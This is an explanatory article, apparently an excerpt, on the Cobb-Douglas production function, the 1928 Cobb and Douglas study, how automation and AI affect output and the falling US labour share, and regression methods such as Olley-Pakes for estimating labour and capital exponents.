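# Cobb-Douglas labour and capital weights and the effect of automation on output

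## The Cobb-Douglas function and what its exponents mean

The Cobb-Douglas production function is a formula that relates the output of a firm, an industry or a country to the labour and capital it uses. Economists have used it for about a century, often to work out why output changed. Suppose a firm buys machines, employs fewer people and produces more. The machines may explain the whole rise, or the firm may have improved its methods in the same year and would have grown anyway. The machines may also have added a great deal of output, with the loss of staff offsetting part of the gain. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell which explanation is right from the output figure alone. We need to know how much output changes when only capital changes, and how much it changes when only labour changes. The function expresses each of these effects as a single number.

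### The formula

Y = A × K^α × L^β

Y is output. For a firm, the usual measure is value added, which is sales minus purchased materials and services. A furniture maker with sales of £10 million and bills of £6 million for timber, power and haulage has a value added of £4 million. If it dismisses its drivers and pays a haulage company instead, its sales may not change, but its value added falls, so measured output falls along with labour.

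K is capital, meaning the buildings, machinery, equipment and software that a producer uses repeatedly. L is labour, ideally measured in hours worked, though many studies have only a count of employees. A is total factor productivity, which covers whatever changes output without a change in measured capital or labour, including better methods, better management and measurement errors.

The two powers, α and β, are the capital exponent and the labour weight. Their meaning is easier to see in logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum:

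ln Y = ln A + α ln K + β ln L

A small change in the logarithm of a quantity is very nearly the percentage change in that quantity. So α is the percentage rise in output from 1% more capital when labour and productivity stay fixed, and β is the same for labour. Economists call a ratio of two percentage changes an elasticity. It has no units, so α is the same whether a firm values its machines in pounds or dollars.

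With a labour weight of 0.67, cutting hours by 10% lowers output by about 6.8%, because 0.9^0.67 is about 0.932. Multiplying 10% by 0.67 gives 6.7%, which is close enough here, but this shortcut is less accurate for big changes. Halving hours lowers output by 37%, while the shortcut gives 33.5%. If the capital exponent is 0.33, the firm needs about 24% more capital to make up for the 10% cut in hours.

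The sum of the exponents determines how output changes when capital and labour grow in the same proportion. Doubling both multiplies output by 2^(α + β). If the exponents sum to 1, output doubles, which economists call constant returns to scale. If they sum to 1.1, output rises to 2.14 times its old level (increasing returns), and if they sum to 0.9, it rises to only 1.87 times (decreasing returns). Economists commonly assume constant returns, which makes β equal to 1 − α and leaves only one exponent to find.

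### Marginal products, and two misreadings

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. In this function, the marginal product of capital is α × Y/K and that of labour is β × Y/L. If each exponent is below 1, each marginal product falls as its own input grows. Suppose a factory with 100 machines makes 100 units a day, its capital exponent is 0.33, and its staff stays the same. A second hundred machines adds about 26 units, a third hundred adds 18, and a fourth adds 14. The gains shrink because the same hours of labour are spread over more machines, even though the new machines are as good as the old ones.

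The same machines raise the marginal product of labour, because Y rises while L stays fixed. This holds for any positive α and β, as long as nothing else changes. If machines can make an hour of work less productive, a Cobb-Douglas function has to represent that effect somewhere other than in K.

The exponents describe how output responds to a change in labour or capital, starting from whatever mix of people and machines is already there. People often misread them as proportions, but a labour weight of 0.67 does not mean that people make up two thirds of the inputs or do two thirds of the work. The formula multiplies the inputs, so output is zero if either of them is zero, and no part of the output can be attributed to either input alone. A plant with forty robots and three operators could in principle have the same exponents as a workshop with forty joiners and three lathes.

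### The 1928 study

In 1927 Paul Douglas, an economist who later became a US senator, was lecturing at Amherst College, where Charles Cobb taught mathematics. One aim of their 1928 paper, *A Theory of Production*, was to find out how much of the growth of American manufacturing came from more labour and capital and how much from better technique. Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of Douglas's Production Function Research Program*, gives a detailed account of their work.

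The study covered 1899 to 1922 and used series for output, labour and capital. For output, Douglas used an existing index of physical production. For labour, he took the average number of wage earners from the census of manufactures and filled the years between censuses using figures from New Jersey, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania. This count excluded clerical staff and did not account for hours worked. Capital was the hardest to measure because Douglas wanted only fixed capital (buildings, tools and machinery, but not stocks of materials), which some censuses did not report separately. The reported values were also probably original costs, so he had to estimate how much of each year's capital dated from each earlier year, then adjust the values with a price index he built from wages and the prices of commodities such as pig iron and coke.

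Douglas (1967), in *Comments on the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, recalled plotting the three series on logarithmic paper. Capital grew fastest and labour slowest, and the output curve ran between them, a quarter to a third of the way up from labour. This is already most of the function. With constant returns the logarithmic formula rearranges to

ln Y − ln L = ln A + α (ln K − ln L)

and if ln A is close to zero, α is simply the fraction of the gap between the labour curve and the capital curve at which output lies. Smirnov and Wang (2019), in *The Cobb-Douglas production function revisited*, came to much the same number from growth rates alone. They fitted a steady rate to each series and got 2.55% a year for labour, 3.59% for output and 6.47% for capital. Output's rate lies 27% of the way from labour's to capital's, and their capital exponent is accordingly 0.27.

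Douglas asked Cobb for a formula. Cobb proposed the function with constant returns built in, and the two men estimated the labour exponent by least squares, the method that makes the sum of the squared gaps between a formula and the data as small as possible. (The method has biases of its own when firms choose their inputs in the light of their productivity.) The result was

Y = 1.01 × L^0.75 × K^0.25

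with every series set to 100 in 1899. On average the formula missed actual output by 4.2%, and the correlation between the two was 0.97. Douglas foresaw the complaint that any series that grow together would fit as well, livestock in Wisconsin included. He replied that the formula also followed the short-run swings of output around its moving average, where the correlation was 0.93. Cobb was more cautious and described the purpose of the paper as "not to state results, but to illustrate a method of attack."

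Felipe and Adams (2005), in *“A Theory of Production”: The Estimation of the Cobb-Douglas Function*, reprint the data, which makes it possible to put single years through the formula:

| Year | Labour | Capital | Actual output | Output from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 101 |
| 1908 | 121 | 185 | 126 | 136 |
| 1909 | 140 | 198 | 155 | 154 |
| 1916 | 182 | 298 | 225 | 208 |
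| 1921 | 147 | 417 | 179 | 193 |
| 1922 | 161 | 431 | 240 | 208 |

The formula overestimates output in the slumps of 1908 and 1921 and tends to underestimate it in good years. Douglas attributed this to his capital index, which measured all existing machinery whether or not it was in use, so a factory standing idle in a slump still counted in full. His labour index had a similar defect, since it counted workers and not their hours.

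The gap in 1922 is harder to explain. Actual output was 240 against a fitted 208, the largest gap in the series. The change from 1916 to 1922 also matches the case of the firm that buys machines. Over those six years American manufacturing cut its workforce by 12%, increased its capital by 45% and produced about 7% more. With exponents of 0.75 and 0.25, the added capital almost exactly cancels the lost labour, so the formula gives 208 for both years. On this reading neither input caused the rise. It came from better technique, fuller use of the plant or faults in the indexes, and the 1928 equation cannot separate these causes. Its constant of 1.01 is the same in every year, so it does not allow for productivity growth. Sumner Slichter, the economist who discussed the paper at its first presentation, objected that it had no term for technological change. Economists now call such gaps Solow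 residuals, after Robert Solow's work of the 1950s, and the blog post *A Theory of Production* (2015) points out that Cobb and Douglas were already plotting them.

The result for 1916–1922 also depends heavily on the exponents. Handsaker and Douglas (1937), in *The Theory of Marginal Productivity Tested by Data for Manufacturing*, note that for the years up to 1916 alone, exponents of 2/3 for labour and 1/3 for capital came closer to actual output. With those values, the change in inputs between 1916 and 1922 raises output by about 4%, more than half of the actual increase. Raising the capital exponent from 0.25 to 0.33, well within the range that the same data allowed, therefore changes the estimated effect of machines from merely offsetting the loss of workers to explaining most of the growth. Douglas kept estimating the function for twenty years, using American and Commonwealth data, and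 ended with about 0.65 for labour and 0.35 for capital.

The paper's reputation also benefited greatly from a calculation by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research institute, that wages and salaries made up 74% of the value added in manufacturing between 1909 and 1919. Douglas later gave the figure as 74.1%. It was already in the 1928 paper, although some accounts treat it as a later confirmation of the labour exponent. It is a share of income, which equals the exponent only under conditions such as perfect competition. In *On the Cobb–Douglas Production Function*, Border (2004) writes that the work began when Douglas asked Cobb for a formula that would explain a steady 74%, but Douglas's own recollection starts with the curves on logarithmic paper. The NBER later revised labour's share down to around 65%, about where Douglas's later exponents also settled, so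 the agreement was looser than it looked in 1928.

The formula predates its name. Douglas credited it to the English economist Philip Wicksteed, and the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell had used it in 1901, as *Pareto and the Wicksell–Cobb–Douglas Functional Form* (1998) records. According to Biddle's *Progress through Regression*, the new idea in 1928 was to estimate the exponents statistically from data on inputs and output.

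### Where automation enters the equation

Automation means transferring a task, a unit of work, from labour to capital, which here includes software and AI. Automation can appear in the equation in three places.

Automation enters the function most simply as an increase in K, the amount of capital. A warehouse with twenty sorting machines that buys five more has 25% more of that equipment. If the rest of its capital also grows by 25% and capital's exponent is 0.33, output rises by about 8% and the exponents stay the same.

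Automation can also change α. When a machine takes over a task that only people could do before, such as reading the labels on parcels, output depends more on capital and less on hours. The capital exponent rises and, under constant returns, the labour weight falls by the same amount. A 10% cut in hours then reduces the warehouse's output by less than the 6.8% it would have lost at a labour weight of 0.67. The amount of output that the change in weights itself adds depends on capital per worker.

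The third place automation can appear is A, the productivity term. Better routing software may let the same staff and machines handle more parcels a day. If nobody records the software as capital, the whole gain appears as higher productivity.

One purchase can change K, α and A in the same month, and the firm's accounts will show a bigger capital stock, a smaller payroll and more output whichever change had the largest effect. Cobb and Douglas held α and A constant for all 24 years, so their equation could represent automation only as an increase in K.

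## Reading the exponents from wages, profits and costs

Cobb and Douglas's labour exponent of 0.75 was very close to the 74% of value added that went to wages. Many growth studies read the labour weight from the accounts of a firm or a country instead of fitting an equation, and their usual exponents of about 0.67 for labour and 0.33 for capital are rounded income shares. This shortcut depends on firms hiring, investing and setting prices as textbooks assume. When they don't, the labour share can be well below the labour weight.

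### Why the labour share can equal the labour weight

The furniture maker has sales of £10 million and value added of £4 million. If its staff work 80,000 hours a year and cost £26 an hour, including benefits and employer taxes, its payroll is £2.08 million and the labour share is 52% of value added. Whether the labour weight is also 0.52 depends on how the firm chooses the number of people it employs.

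Labour's marginal product is β × Y/L, so if an hour costs w, each extra unit that the firm makes by adding labour costs

w ÷ (β × Y/L) = wL ÷ (βY)

The firm could also make the extra unit by adding capital. If R is the cost of using one unit of capital for a year, the extra unit then costs RK ÷ (αY). Suppose it costs £8 with more labour and £10 with more machinery. The firm can save money by using slightly more labour and slightly less machinery. As it does so, labour's marginal product falls and that of machinery rises, until an extra unit costs the same either way. That cost is the marginal cost, MC, and rearranging gives

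wL = β × MC × Y

RK = α × MC × Y

This much assumes that the firm minimises cost, that it can change both inputs freely, and that its own hiring doesn't move the wage. The remaining step concerns the price of its product. If the firm has to accept the market price P, it gains by expanding whenever P is above marginal cost, and so do its competitors. Their extra output pushes the price down until P equals MC. Putting P in place of MC and dividing by PY, which is value added in money, gives

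wL ÷ PY = β

RK ÷ PY = α

The left side of the upper equation is the labour share. The furniture maker's value added per hour is £50. With a labour weight of 0.52, the last hour brings in 0.52 × £50 = £26, which equals its cost. With constant returns the two shares add up to 1, so labour and capital costs use up all the value added and leave no pure profit.

### Markups, power over wages and slow adjustment

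Most firms have some control over their prices. The markup, μ, is the price divided by marginal cost, so P = μ × MC, and the result becomes

labour share = β ÷ μ

A labour share of 52% therefore fits a labour weight of 0.52 with no markup (μ = 1) or a weight of 0.65 with a markup of 1.25 equally well. Adding 10% more labour raises output by 5.1% if the weight is 0.52 and by 6.4% if it is 0.65.

Someone who assumes constant returns and overlooks a markup of 1.25 will also get the capital exponent wrong, putting it at 0.48 instead of 0.35, because they count pure profit as part of capital's contribution. They will expect 10% more machinery to raise output by 4.7%, when the true increase is 3.4%. This is a serious error in a study of automation because it overstates the effect of new equipment by nearly 40%.

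A firm may also have power over wages. If it is the main employer in a small town, it may have to raise everybody's pay to attract more people, so it stops hiring while an extra hour of work still brings in more than the wage. Suppose the furniture maker sells at a competitive price but pays £26 for an hour that brings in £32.50. Its labour weight is 0.65, because 0.65 × £50 is £32.50, but its labour share is again 52%. Strong unions can instead push the labour share above the labour weight if they bargain over staffing as well as pay, because an employer may then keep people whose last hour brings in less than it costs.

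A firm's labour share can also differ from its labour exponent because the firm can't change its staff and machinery overnight. If a slump cuts the furniture maker's value added to £3.6 million and the firm keeps all its staff, its labour share jumps to 58% although the exponents are the same. If a firm installs machines in spring after promising not to dismiss anyone before winter, its labour share would be misleading for most of that year. Averaging over several years removes much of this noise, but it doesn't correct for markups or an employer's power over wages, which can last for decades.

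### Cost shares and the rental price of capital

A markup distorts the labour share because value added includes pure profit. Dividing payroll by the total cost of labour and capital leaves that profit out. From the two cost equations,

wL ÷ (wL + RK) = β ÷ (α + β)

Labour's share of total cost is α/(α + β), because marginal cost and output cancel out of the ratio, and it doesn't depend on the product's price. With constant returns, α + β is 1, so labour's cost share equals the labour weight whatever the markup. If the exponents sum to 1.1, a cost share of 0.65 implies a labour weight of 0.715. In that case the economist needs a separate estimate of returns to scale, usually from a regression. Cost shares also suit activities that have no sales of their own, such as research at an AI company.

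The method still requires firms to minimise cost and adjust freely, and an employer's power over wages distorts its results. In the small-town case, labour's cost share is about 60%, although the labour weight is 0.65.

The difficult part is finding R. Payroll is in the accounts, but most firms own their buildings and machines and pay nobody rent for them. Economists therefore calculate what a year's use of an asset costs its owner, which they call the rental price of capital:

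R = price of the asset × (interest + depreciation − rate of price increase)

Suppose a machine costs £100,000. The money tied up in it could have earned 8% elsewhere at similar risk, which is £8,000 a year. Age and wear reduce its value by 7% a year, or £7,000. The price of such machines rises by 1% a year, which offsets £1,000 of this cost. A year's use therefore costs £14,000, before any taxes.

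The rental price varies greatly between assets. At 8% interest, using a server for a year costs 43% of its purchase price if it loses 25% of its value through ageing and server prices fall by 10%. Using a building for a year costs 7% of its purchase price if it depreciates by 2% and property prices rise by 3%. So £1 million of servers has about the same annual cost as £6 million of buildings. A study that applied one average rate to all assets would badly understate the capital costs of a firm that had moved heavily into computing.

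If the furniture maker has £8 million of capital with a rental price of 14%, its capital costs £1.12 million a year. Labour and capital together cost £3.2 million, and labour makes up 65% of that, so on these figures the labour weight is 0.65. The other £0.8 million of value added is pure profit, so value added is 1.25 times cost, which is the markup.

The result is sensitive to the interest rate, which is hard to estimate because it has to include a reward for risk. At 5% interest, labour's cost share would be 70%, and at 12% it would be 59%. At 18%, capital costs would equal the whole £1.92 million that doesn't go to labour, and labour's cost share would be back at 52%. Some statistical agencies set the return on capital this way, at whatever rate leaves no profit left over, so their cost shares are the same as income shares and have the same markup problem.

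### Measuring the labour share

The labour share itself also depends on what the accounts include. The furniture maker could report any of these figures for the same year:

| Calculation | Labour share |
|---|---|
| Payroll divided by value added | 52% |
| The same, with 2,000 unpaid hours by the owner priced at £26 | 53% |
| Payroll divided by value added after £0.56 million of depreciation | 60% |
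| Payroll divided by value added, with £0.3 million of purchased software treated as investment | 48% |
| Payroll divided by sales | 21% |

The income of the self-employed is partly pay for their work and partly a return on their capital, and no record separates the two. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the official US figure is calculated as if proprietors earned the same per hour as employees in their sector. This can produce a negative return on capital. Suppose a self-employed plumber works 2,000 hours in a trade where employees earn £25 an hour. The method counts £50,000 as labour income, so if the business made only £40,000, the calculated return on the van and tools is minus £10,000. Some researchers avoid the problem by studying only corporations.

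Gross value added includes depreciation, the amount a firm has to spend to keep its capital intact. Net shares leave depreciation out, so they better show who ends up with the income. Gross shares are the right ones for reading the exponents of a function whose output is gross value added, because the rental price of capital includes depreciation.

The choice between the gross and net labour share also affects how unusual the recent fall looks. Grossman and Oberfield (2021), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, compare the two for American nonfinancial corporations. Both fell by 6 to 7 percentage points between the 1980s and the 2010s. The gross share was fairly stable until 2000, then dropped below its historical range. The net share rose between 1940 and 1980, so its recent level has a precedent.

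The labour share also depends on how software is counted. If the furniture maker treats £0.3 million of software as a purchased service, it deducts the bill when calculating value added. If it treats the software as an investment, value added is £0.3 million higher with the same payroll, so the labour share is 3.6 percentage points lower. The US national accounts have counted software as investment since 1999 and research and development since 2013, so growth in this spending tends to lower the measured share. Staff training and brand-building mostly still count as expenses.

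AI subscriptions usually count as purchased services. Suppose the furniture maker replaces £100,000 of clerical work with a £100,000 subscription. Payroll and value added both fall by £100,000, and the labour share falls from 52% to 51%. The firm's capital stock doesn't change, so the automation doesn't appear in its capital accounts.

The 21% in the last row of the table is also a valid share, but it belongs to a function in which output is sales and materials are a third input. The two bases are easy to mix up when using markups, and many published markups refer to sales. The furniture maker's pure profit of £0.8 million implies a markup of 1.25 on value added but only 1.09 on sales, since materials, labour and capital together cost £9.2 million. Multiplying the 52% share by 1.09 gives a labour weight of 0.57 instead of the correct 0.65.

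### The record low in the United States

The official US labour share series covers the nonfarm business sector, which produced about 76% of gross domestic product in 2025. It leaves out farms, government, nonprofit institutions and households, including owner-occupied housing. On 3 September 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labour share for the second quarter at 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Its first estimate, reported by GDN Online in August, was 52.9%.

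The third-quarter figure, published in November, was 53.0%. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) describes this as a decline to a new record low, so the agency must have revised the second-quarter figure upwards. Differences of a few tenths of a point between quarters therefore mean little, but the long-run fall is far larger than any of these revisions. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that the share stayed roughly between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century. Scheid (2026) gives averages of 62.4% for the 1980s and 55.5% since the start of 2020.

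International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) gives an even lower number, 49.6% for the third quarter. This is employees' pay and benefits divided by gross domestic income. It counts no self-employment income as labour income, and its denominator includes housing and government, so the gap between 49.6% and 53.0% comes from definitions.

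### Competing explanations

Grossman and Oberfield review five groups of explanations for the decline in the labour share. One is technological change, which includes automation. If machines take over tasks from people, β falls and the labour share falls with it.

Globalisation could lower the average labour weight β in American industry even if no factory changed how it works. If firms move their most labour-intensive stages of production to China, the stages that remain in the United States use more capital on average. Growing market power among large firms would instead raise the markup μ, which shrinks the labour share at any given β. Weaker unions would let employers pay less relative to the revenue an hour of work brings in.

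The remaining explanations concern the workforce, which has aged and become better educated. In a Cobb-Douglas function with fixed exponents, a change in the supply of labour or skill can't alter labour's share of income, because pay per unit of labour moves by just enough to offset it. These explanations can therefore hold only if the exponents change or the production function is different.

There is evidence for all of these causes, but together they explain too much. Grossman and Oberfield counted more than 12,000 books and papers on the subject from a single decade, and found that the proposed causes together account for the fall in the labour share many times over. This is partly because many studies compare industries, regions or countries. Suppose the labour share fell by 5 points more in industries that bought many robots than in industries that bought few. This difference can't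 simply be scaled up to the whole economy, because the comparison leaves out any effect that widespread use of robots has on conditions all the industries share, such as the average wage and the interest rate.

The causes also overlap. Cheaper computing might help a retailer automate its warehouses, outgrow its rivals and raise its markups. One researcher could then attribute the fall in its labour share to automation, and another to market power. Grossman and Oberfield add that journals may favour studies of forces that lower the labour share over studies of forces that raise it.

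They concluded that economists still did not firmly understand why the share had fallen or know whether the fall would last. They thought a continuing decline was unlikely because they expected other forces in the economy to stabilise the share. The record lows of 2026 count against that forecast so far.

### A falling share and automation

Rising markups alone could explain the fall in the labour share from 0.62 in the 1980s to 0.53 now. If firms had no markup in either period, the labour weight fell by the same amount, much as we would expect if machines had taken over many tasks. But if the labour weight was 0.65 the whole time, a rise in the average markup from 1.04 to 1.23 would produce the same two labour shares without any task passing from people to machines. Today a 10% cut in hours would lower output by 5.4% if the labour weight is 0.53, but by 6.6% if it is 0.65.

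Automation can also happen without lowering the labour share. If a warehouse doubles its capital and the exponents stay the same, the labour share remains β ÷ μ, because the machines raise output per hour and the value of an extra hour of labour in the same proportion. Better software that raises A doesn't change the share either. Of the three ways automation can enter the function, only a change in α affects the labour share. This fits the decades after the Second World War, when American firms bought enormous amounts of machinery and the share barely moved.

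The latest data are also inconclusive. The labour share is the labour cost of a unit of output divided by the price of that unit, so it falls whenever prices rise faster than unit labour costs. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, unit labour costs rose by 2.4%, according to Times of Oman, and the labour share fell by 1.6%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series. These figures imply that the price of a unit of value added rose by about 4%. Output per hour grew by 2.1%, its average rate since 1947, whereas a sudden wave of automation would probably have pushed that rate up. Wider profit margins could produce the same figures, as could higher oil prices, which bring oil producers more money for the same barrels and hours of work.

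Scheid attributes the fall at least partly to the adoption of AI. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports, however, that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the low share largely predate the AI boom and come from a decade of older automation, capital spending and restraint in hiring. Daco also points to record profit margins and to gains concentrated in a limited number of firms. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that AI had caused "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, according to Reuters. If that is right, AI can have contributed only a small part of a decline that began more than twenty years ago.

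## Estimating the exponents by regression

Reading the labour weight from a firm's accounts requires a lot of assumptions about how the firm hires and sets prices. A regression needs only records of output, labour and capital, but it can give the wrong weight because firms don't choose their staffing levels at random. If firms with 10% more staff and the same machinery produce 6% more on average, the regression estimates a labour weight of about 0.6. But a firm that employs 10% more people usually has a reason, and that reason may also affect its output.

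### The equation

Cobb and Douglas had 24 annual figures for the whole of American manufacturing. Most modern studies use a panel, which follows many firms or plants over several years. For each firm in each year, the equation is

ln Y = a + α ln K + β ln L + ω + ε

The logarithm of productivity, ln A, is the sum of the constant a and two terms that the economist does not observe, ω and ε. The term ω is the part of productivity that managers know or can predict when they decide how many people to employ. Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer (2015), in *Identification Properties of Recent Production Function Estimators*, give managerial ability and the expected rainfall on a farm as examples. The term ε covers unforeseen events, such as an unusual number of breakdowns, and errors in the output figures.

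Least squares gives the right exponents on average if ω and ε are unrelated to the amounts of labour and capital. This assumption is reasonable for ε, since a firm can't respond to something it doesn't foresee, but it is usually false for ω.

### Productive firms hire more people

Suppose two joinery workshops have the same machines, charge the same price and pay the same wage. The true labour weight is 0.6. One workshop is 20% more productive because it has a better foreman. Both keep hiring until the last hour of work brings in only what it costs, and the better-run workshop reaches that point with 58% more staff. Its output is also 58% higher, but would be only 20% higher if both had equal staff. An economist who compares only staff and output will estimate a labour weight of 1.

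This problem is known as simultaneity bias, and the usual reference for it is Marschak and Andrews (1944), in *Random Simultaneous Equations and the Theory of Production*. Its size depends on why firms differ in staffing. Schrimpf (2025), in *Estimating Production Functions*, derives the number of people a firm will hire if it already has its machines and takes prices and wages as given. In logarithms,

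ln L = constant + (α ln K + ω − ln w) ÷ (1 − β)

where w is the wage. Among firms with the same capital, some have more staff because they are more productive and others because local wages are low. Let s be the fraction of this variation in staffing that comes from productivity. If wages and capital are unrelated to productivity and to each other, least squares gives

estimated labour weight = β + s(1 − β)

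estimated capital exponent = α(1 − s)

If the true exponents are 0.6 for labour and 0.4 for capital, and s is one half, the estimates are 0.8 and 0.2. They still add up to 1, so nothing looks wrong. If every firm pays the same wage, s is 1 and the estimates are 1 and 0 whatever the true exponents are.

This is a large error for a study of automation. If a firm cuts its hours by 10% and increases its capital by 50%, its output rises by about 10% under the true exponents but hardly changes under the estimated ones. The estimates therefore make the machines appear only to have made up for the lost hours.

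The estimated capital exponent can also be too high. If a good foreman stays for ten years, the workshop will probably buy more machines as well as hire more people, and the regression will attribute some of the foreman's contribution to the machines. According to Ackerberg's *Lecture Notes* (2017), the labour exponent usually has the larger upward bias, because firms can adjust their staff faster than their capital and so know more about current productivity when they decide how many people to employ.

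### Closures and badly measured capital

The firms that close and disappear from the data aren't a random selection. A firm with a large factory may stay open through several bad years because it expects to earn more from it later, while a small firm with the same low productivity closes. The small firms that remain are therefore unusually productive.

Selective exit biases the estimated exponents downwards, capital's more than labour's, according to Schrimpf's notes. For example, suppose four workshops have equal staff, two with £1 million of machinery and two with £4 million, and in each pair one is 20% more productive than normal and the other 20% less. If the true capital exponent is 0.4, a regression on all four gives 0.4. If the less productive of the two small workshops closes, a regression on the other three gives about 0.25. Researchers can unintentionally make this bias worse if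 they tidy the data by keeping only the firms with records for every year.

Errors in the capital figures also lower the estimated capital exponent. Firms often record machines at their original price and write them down by tax rules, so the recorded value may poorly reflect what the machines can do. If 20% of the variation in recorded capital is random error, a regression on capital alone gives an exponent of 0.32 when the true one is 0.40. If the regression also includes labour, the estimated labour exponent is usually a little too high, because firms with more staff tend to have more capital than a faulty record shows.

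### Comparing firms with their own past

Fixed-effects regression, an early remedy for simultaneity from the 1950s, assumes that each firm's ω never changes. The economist subtracts each firm's average over the years from its yearly output, labour and capital. This removes anything constant, such as the better foreman, so the regression estimates the exponents only from changes within firms.

Fixed effects, which assume that a firm's productivity ω is constant over time, rarely work well. A firm often buys machines because something has changed, perhaps a new manager or a better design, so ω changes in the years that matter most for automation. Ackerberg and colleagues report that fixed effects commonly produce unreasonably low estimates of the capital exponent and of returns to scale.

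Measurement error explains part of this. Suppose recorded capital is typically wrong by 20%, with a new error every year. Firms differ in size by far more than 20%, so a comparison between firms might lower a true exponent of 0.40 only to 0.38. But a typical firm's capital may change by just 20% from one year to the next, and the errors in both years affect the recorded change. Schrimpf gives the bias as approximately

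−α × V(error) ÷ (V(true change) + V(error))

where V is the variance and the error is the one in the recorded change. In this case error makes up two thirds of the variance, and the estimate is 0.13. Griliches and Mairesse, in *Production Functions*, describe this as a general pattern. To escape simultaneity, researchers moved to "thinner and thinner slices of data", which made the other problems worse.

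Dynamic panel methods allow productivity to change, as long as it does so gradually. A common version assumes that

ω = ρω₋₁ + ξ

where the subscript −1 marks last year's value, ρ is the fraction of a productivity advantage that lasts into the next year and ξ is news. If ρ is 0.8, a firm that is 10% more productive than its rivals can expect to be about 8% ahead next year. If it turns out to be 11% ahead, the news is 3%. Subtracting ρ times last year's equation from this year's removes the predictable part:

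ln Y − ρ ln Y₋₁ = (1 − ρ)a + α(ln K − ρ ln K₋₁) + β(ln L − ρ ln L₋₁) + ξ + ε − ρε₋₁

The firm may choose this year's staff in response to ξ, but it chose last year's before anyone knew ξ. If it had to order capital a year ahead, it also chose this year's capital without knowing ξ. The economist therefore looks for the values of α, β and ρ that leave the unexplained part of the equation uncorrelated with last year's labour and with both years' capital.

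Last year's staff numbers are useful for this only if they affect this year's, for instance because hiring and dismissal are expensive. If the link is weak, the estimates will be very imprecise. The method can also allow for permanent differences between firms, but that requires another round of subtraction, which again makes measurement error worse.

### The Olley–Pakes method

In *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry*, Olley and Pakes (1996) studied American plants during a period of deregulation, when many plants opened and closed. They estimated each plant's productivity from its investment. New equipment is worth more to a plant whose managers expect it to be productive, so they should invest more than the managers of a less productive plant with the same capital.

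Several assumptions turn this into a method:

- Next year's expected productivity depends only on this year's.
- New capital takes a year to arrive, so a plant settled this year's capital last year.
- Plants can change their staff freely each year, with no hiring or dismissal costs.
- Among plants with the same capital in the same year, investment rises with ω and depends on nothing else that the economist can't see.

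Under the last assumption, two plants with the same capital and investment must have the same ω. We can therefore write ω as h(K, I), where I is investment and h is an unknown function that may differ from year to year.

In the first stage, the economist puts h into the production function:

ln Y = β ln L + φ(K, I) + ε

φ(K, I) = a + α ln K + h(K, I)

The shape of h is unknown, so φ is usually a polynomial in capital and investment, with their squares, their product and so on. Least squares then estimates the labour exponent by comparing plants that have the same capital and investment but different numbers of staff. It can't yet estimate the capital exponent, because capital enters φ both as an input and as an indicator of productivity.

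The second stage finds the capital exponent by trial and error. The economist guesses a value of α and subtracts α ln K from the estimated φ, which leaves an implied ω for each plant and year, plus an irrelevant constant. A regression of this ω on its value a year earlier separates the predictable part from the unpredictable part. Because the plant chose its capital before the unpredictable part was known, the two should be uncorrelated. If α is too low, some of capital's contribution remains in ω and the correlation tends to be positive, while if α is too high it tends to be negative. A computer tries different values until the correlation disappears.

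For example, two plants might have been equally productive last year, but one now has twice as much capital as the other and, after removing labour's contribution, 27% more output. A single pair proves little because each plant has had its own unexpected change in productivity since then, but if the average difference over many such pairs is also 27%, the capital exponent is about 0.34, since 2^0.34 is about 1.27.

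Olley and Pakes also corrected for closures. They used each plant's capital and investment to estimate the probability that it would still be open a year later, and included this probability when predicting ω. If a plant was likely to close but stayed open, its productivity was probably higher than expected. The first stage needs no such correction, because φ already accounts for everything managers know when they decide whether to close a plant.

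They described their coefficients as "markedly different and more plausible" than those from traditional methods. The last column of this table applies each pair of exponents to a plant that cuts hours by 10% and adds 50% to its capital:

| Method | Labour weight | Capital exponent | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, only plants open throughout | 0.85 | 0.17 | −2% |
| Fixed effects, only plants open throughout | 0.73 | 0.07 | −5% |
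| Least squares, all plants | 0.69 | 0.30 | +5% |
| Fixed effects, all plants | 0.63 | 0.15 | −1% |
| Olley–Pakes, all plants | 0.61 | 0.34 | +8% |

So, depending on the method and the choice of plants, the same industry's records can imply that extra machinery failed to replace the lost hours or that it more than replaced them. With all plants included, the capital exponent is 0.15 with fixed effects and 0.34 with the Olley–Pakes method. Including plants that opened or closed raises the least-squares estimate from 0.17 to 0.30, and the Olley–Pakes method adds only another 0.04. A complete sample does not guarantee that least squares is good enough, because the biases from simultaneity and plant closures may partly cancel in one industry and not in another.

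Their results also show that an industry's productivity can rise without any plant improving. Productivity grew faster after deregulation, mainly because capital moved towards the more productive plants.

Nina Pavcnik's 2002 study of Chilean plants produced a similar ranking. Across eight industries, the average capital exponent was 0.02 with fixed effects, 0.07 with least squares and 0.09 with the Olley–Pakes method. In two industries the fixed-effects exponent was negative, which would mean that extra machinery reduces output. (All these figures are low because materials were a separate input and had most of the weight.)

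### What later researchers changed

The method has trouble with plants that invest nothing. It implies that two plants with the same capital and no investment have the same productivity, although one may be doing fairly well and the other badly. Olley and Pakes left such observations out. Doing the same with the Chilean data in Levinsohn and Petrin's *Estimating Production Functions Using Inputs to Control for Unobservables* (2000) would have removed about half the observations.

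Levinsohn and Petrin (2003) replaced investment with an input such as materials, fuel or electricity. Plants buy these nearly every year, and a more productive plant should buy more of them. The two stages then work as before. This version also allows the costs of buying and installing machinery to differ between plants, which the investment method does not. It still requires all plants to pay the same wages and prices for materials.

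Ackerberg and colleagues found a flaw in the first stage of both methods. Suppose two bakeries have the same ovens and buy the same amount of flour. Levinsohn and Petrin's assumptions imply that they are equally productive. But if they choose their staff on the same basis as their flour, they must also have equal numbers of staff, which leaves no difference in staffing from which to estimate the labour weight. Different local wages don't solve the problem, because a bakery with cheap labour will bake more and buy more flour, so we can no longer infer productivity from flour purchases.

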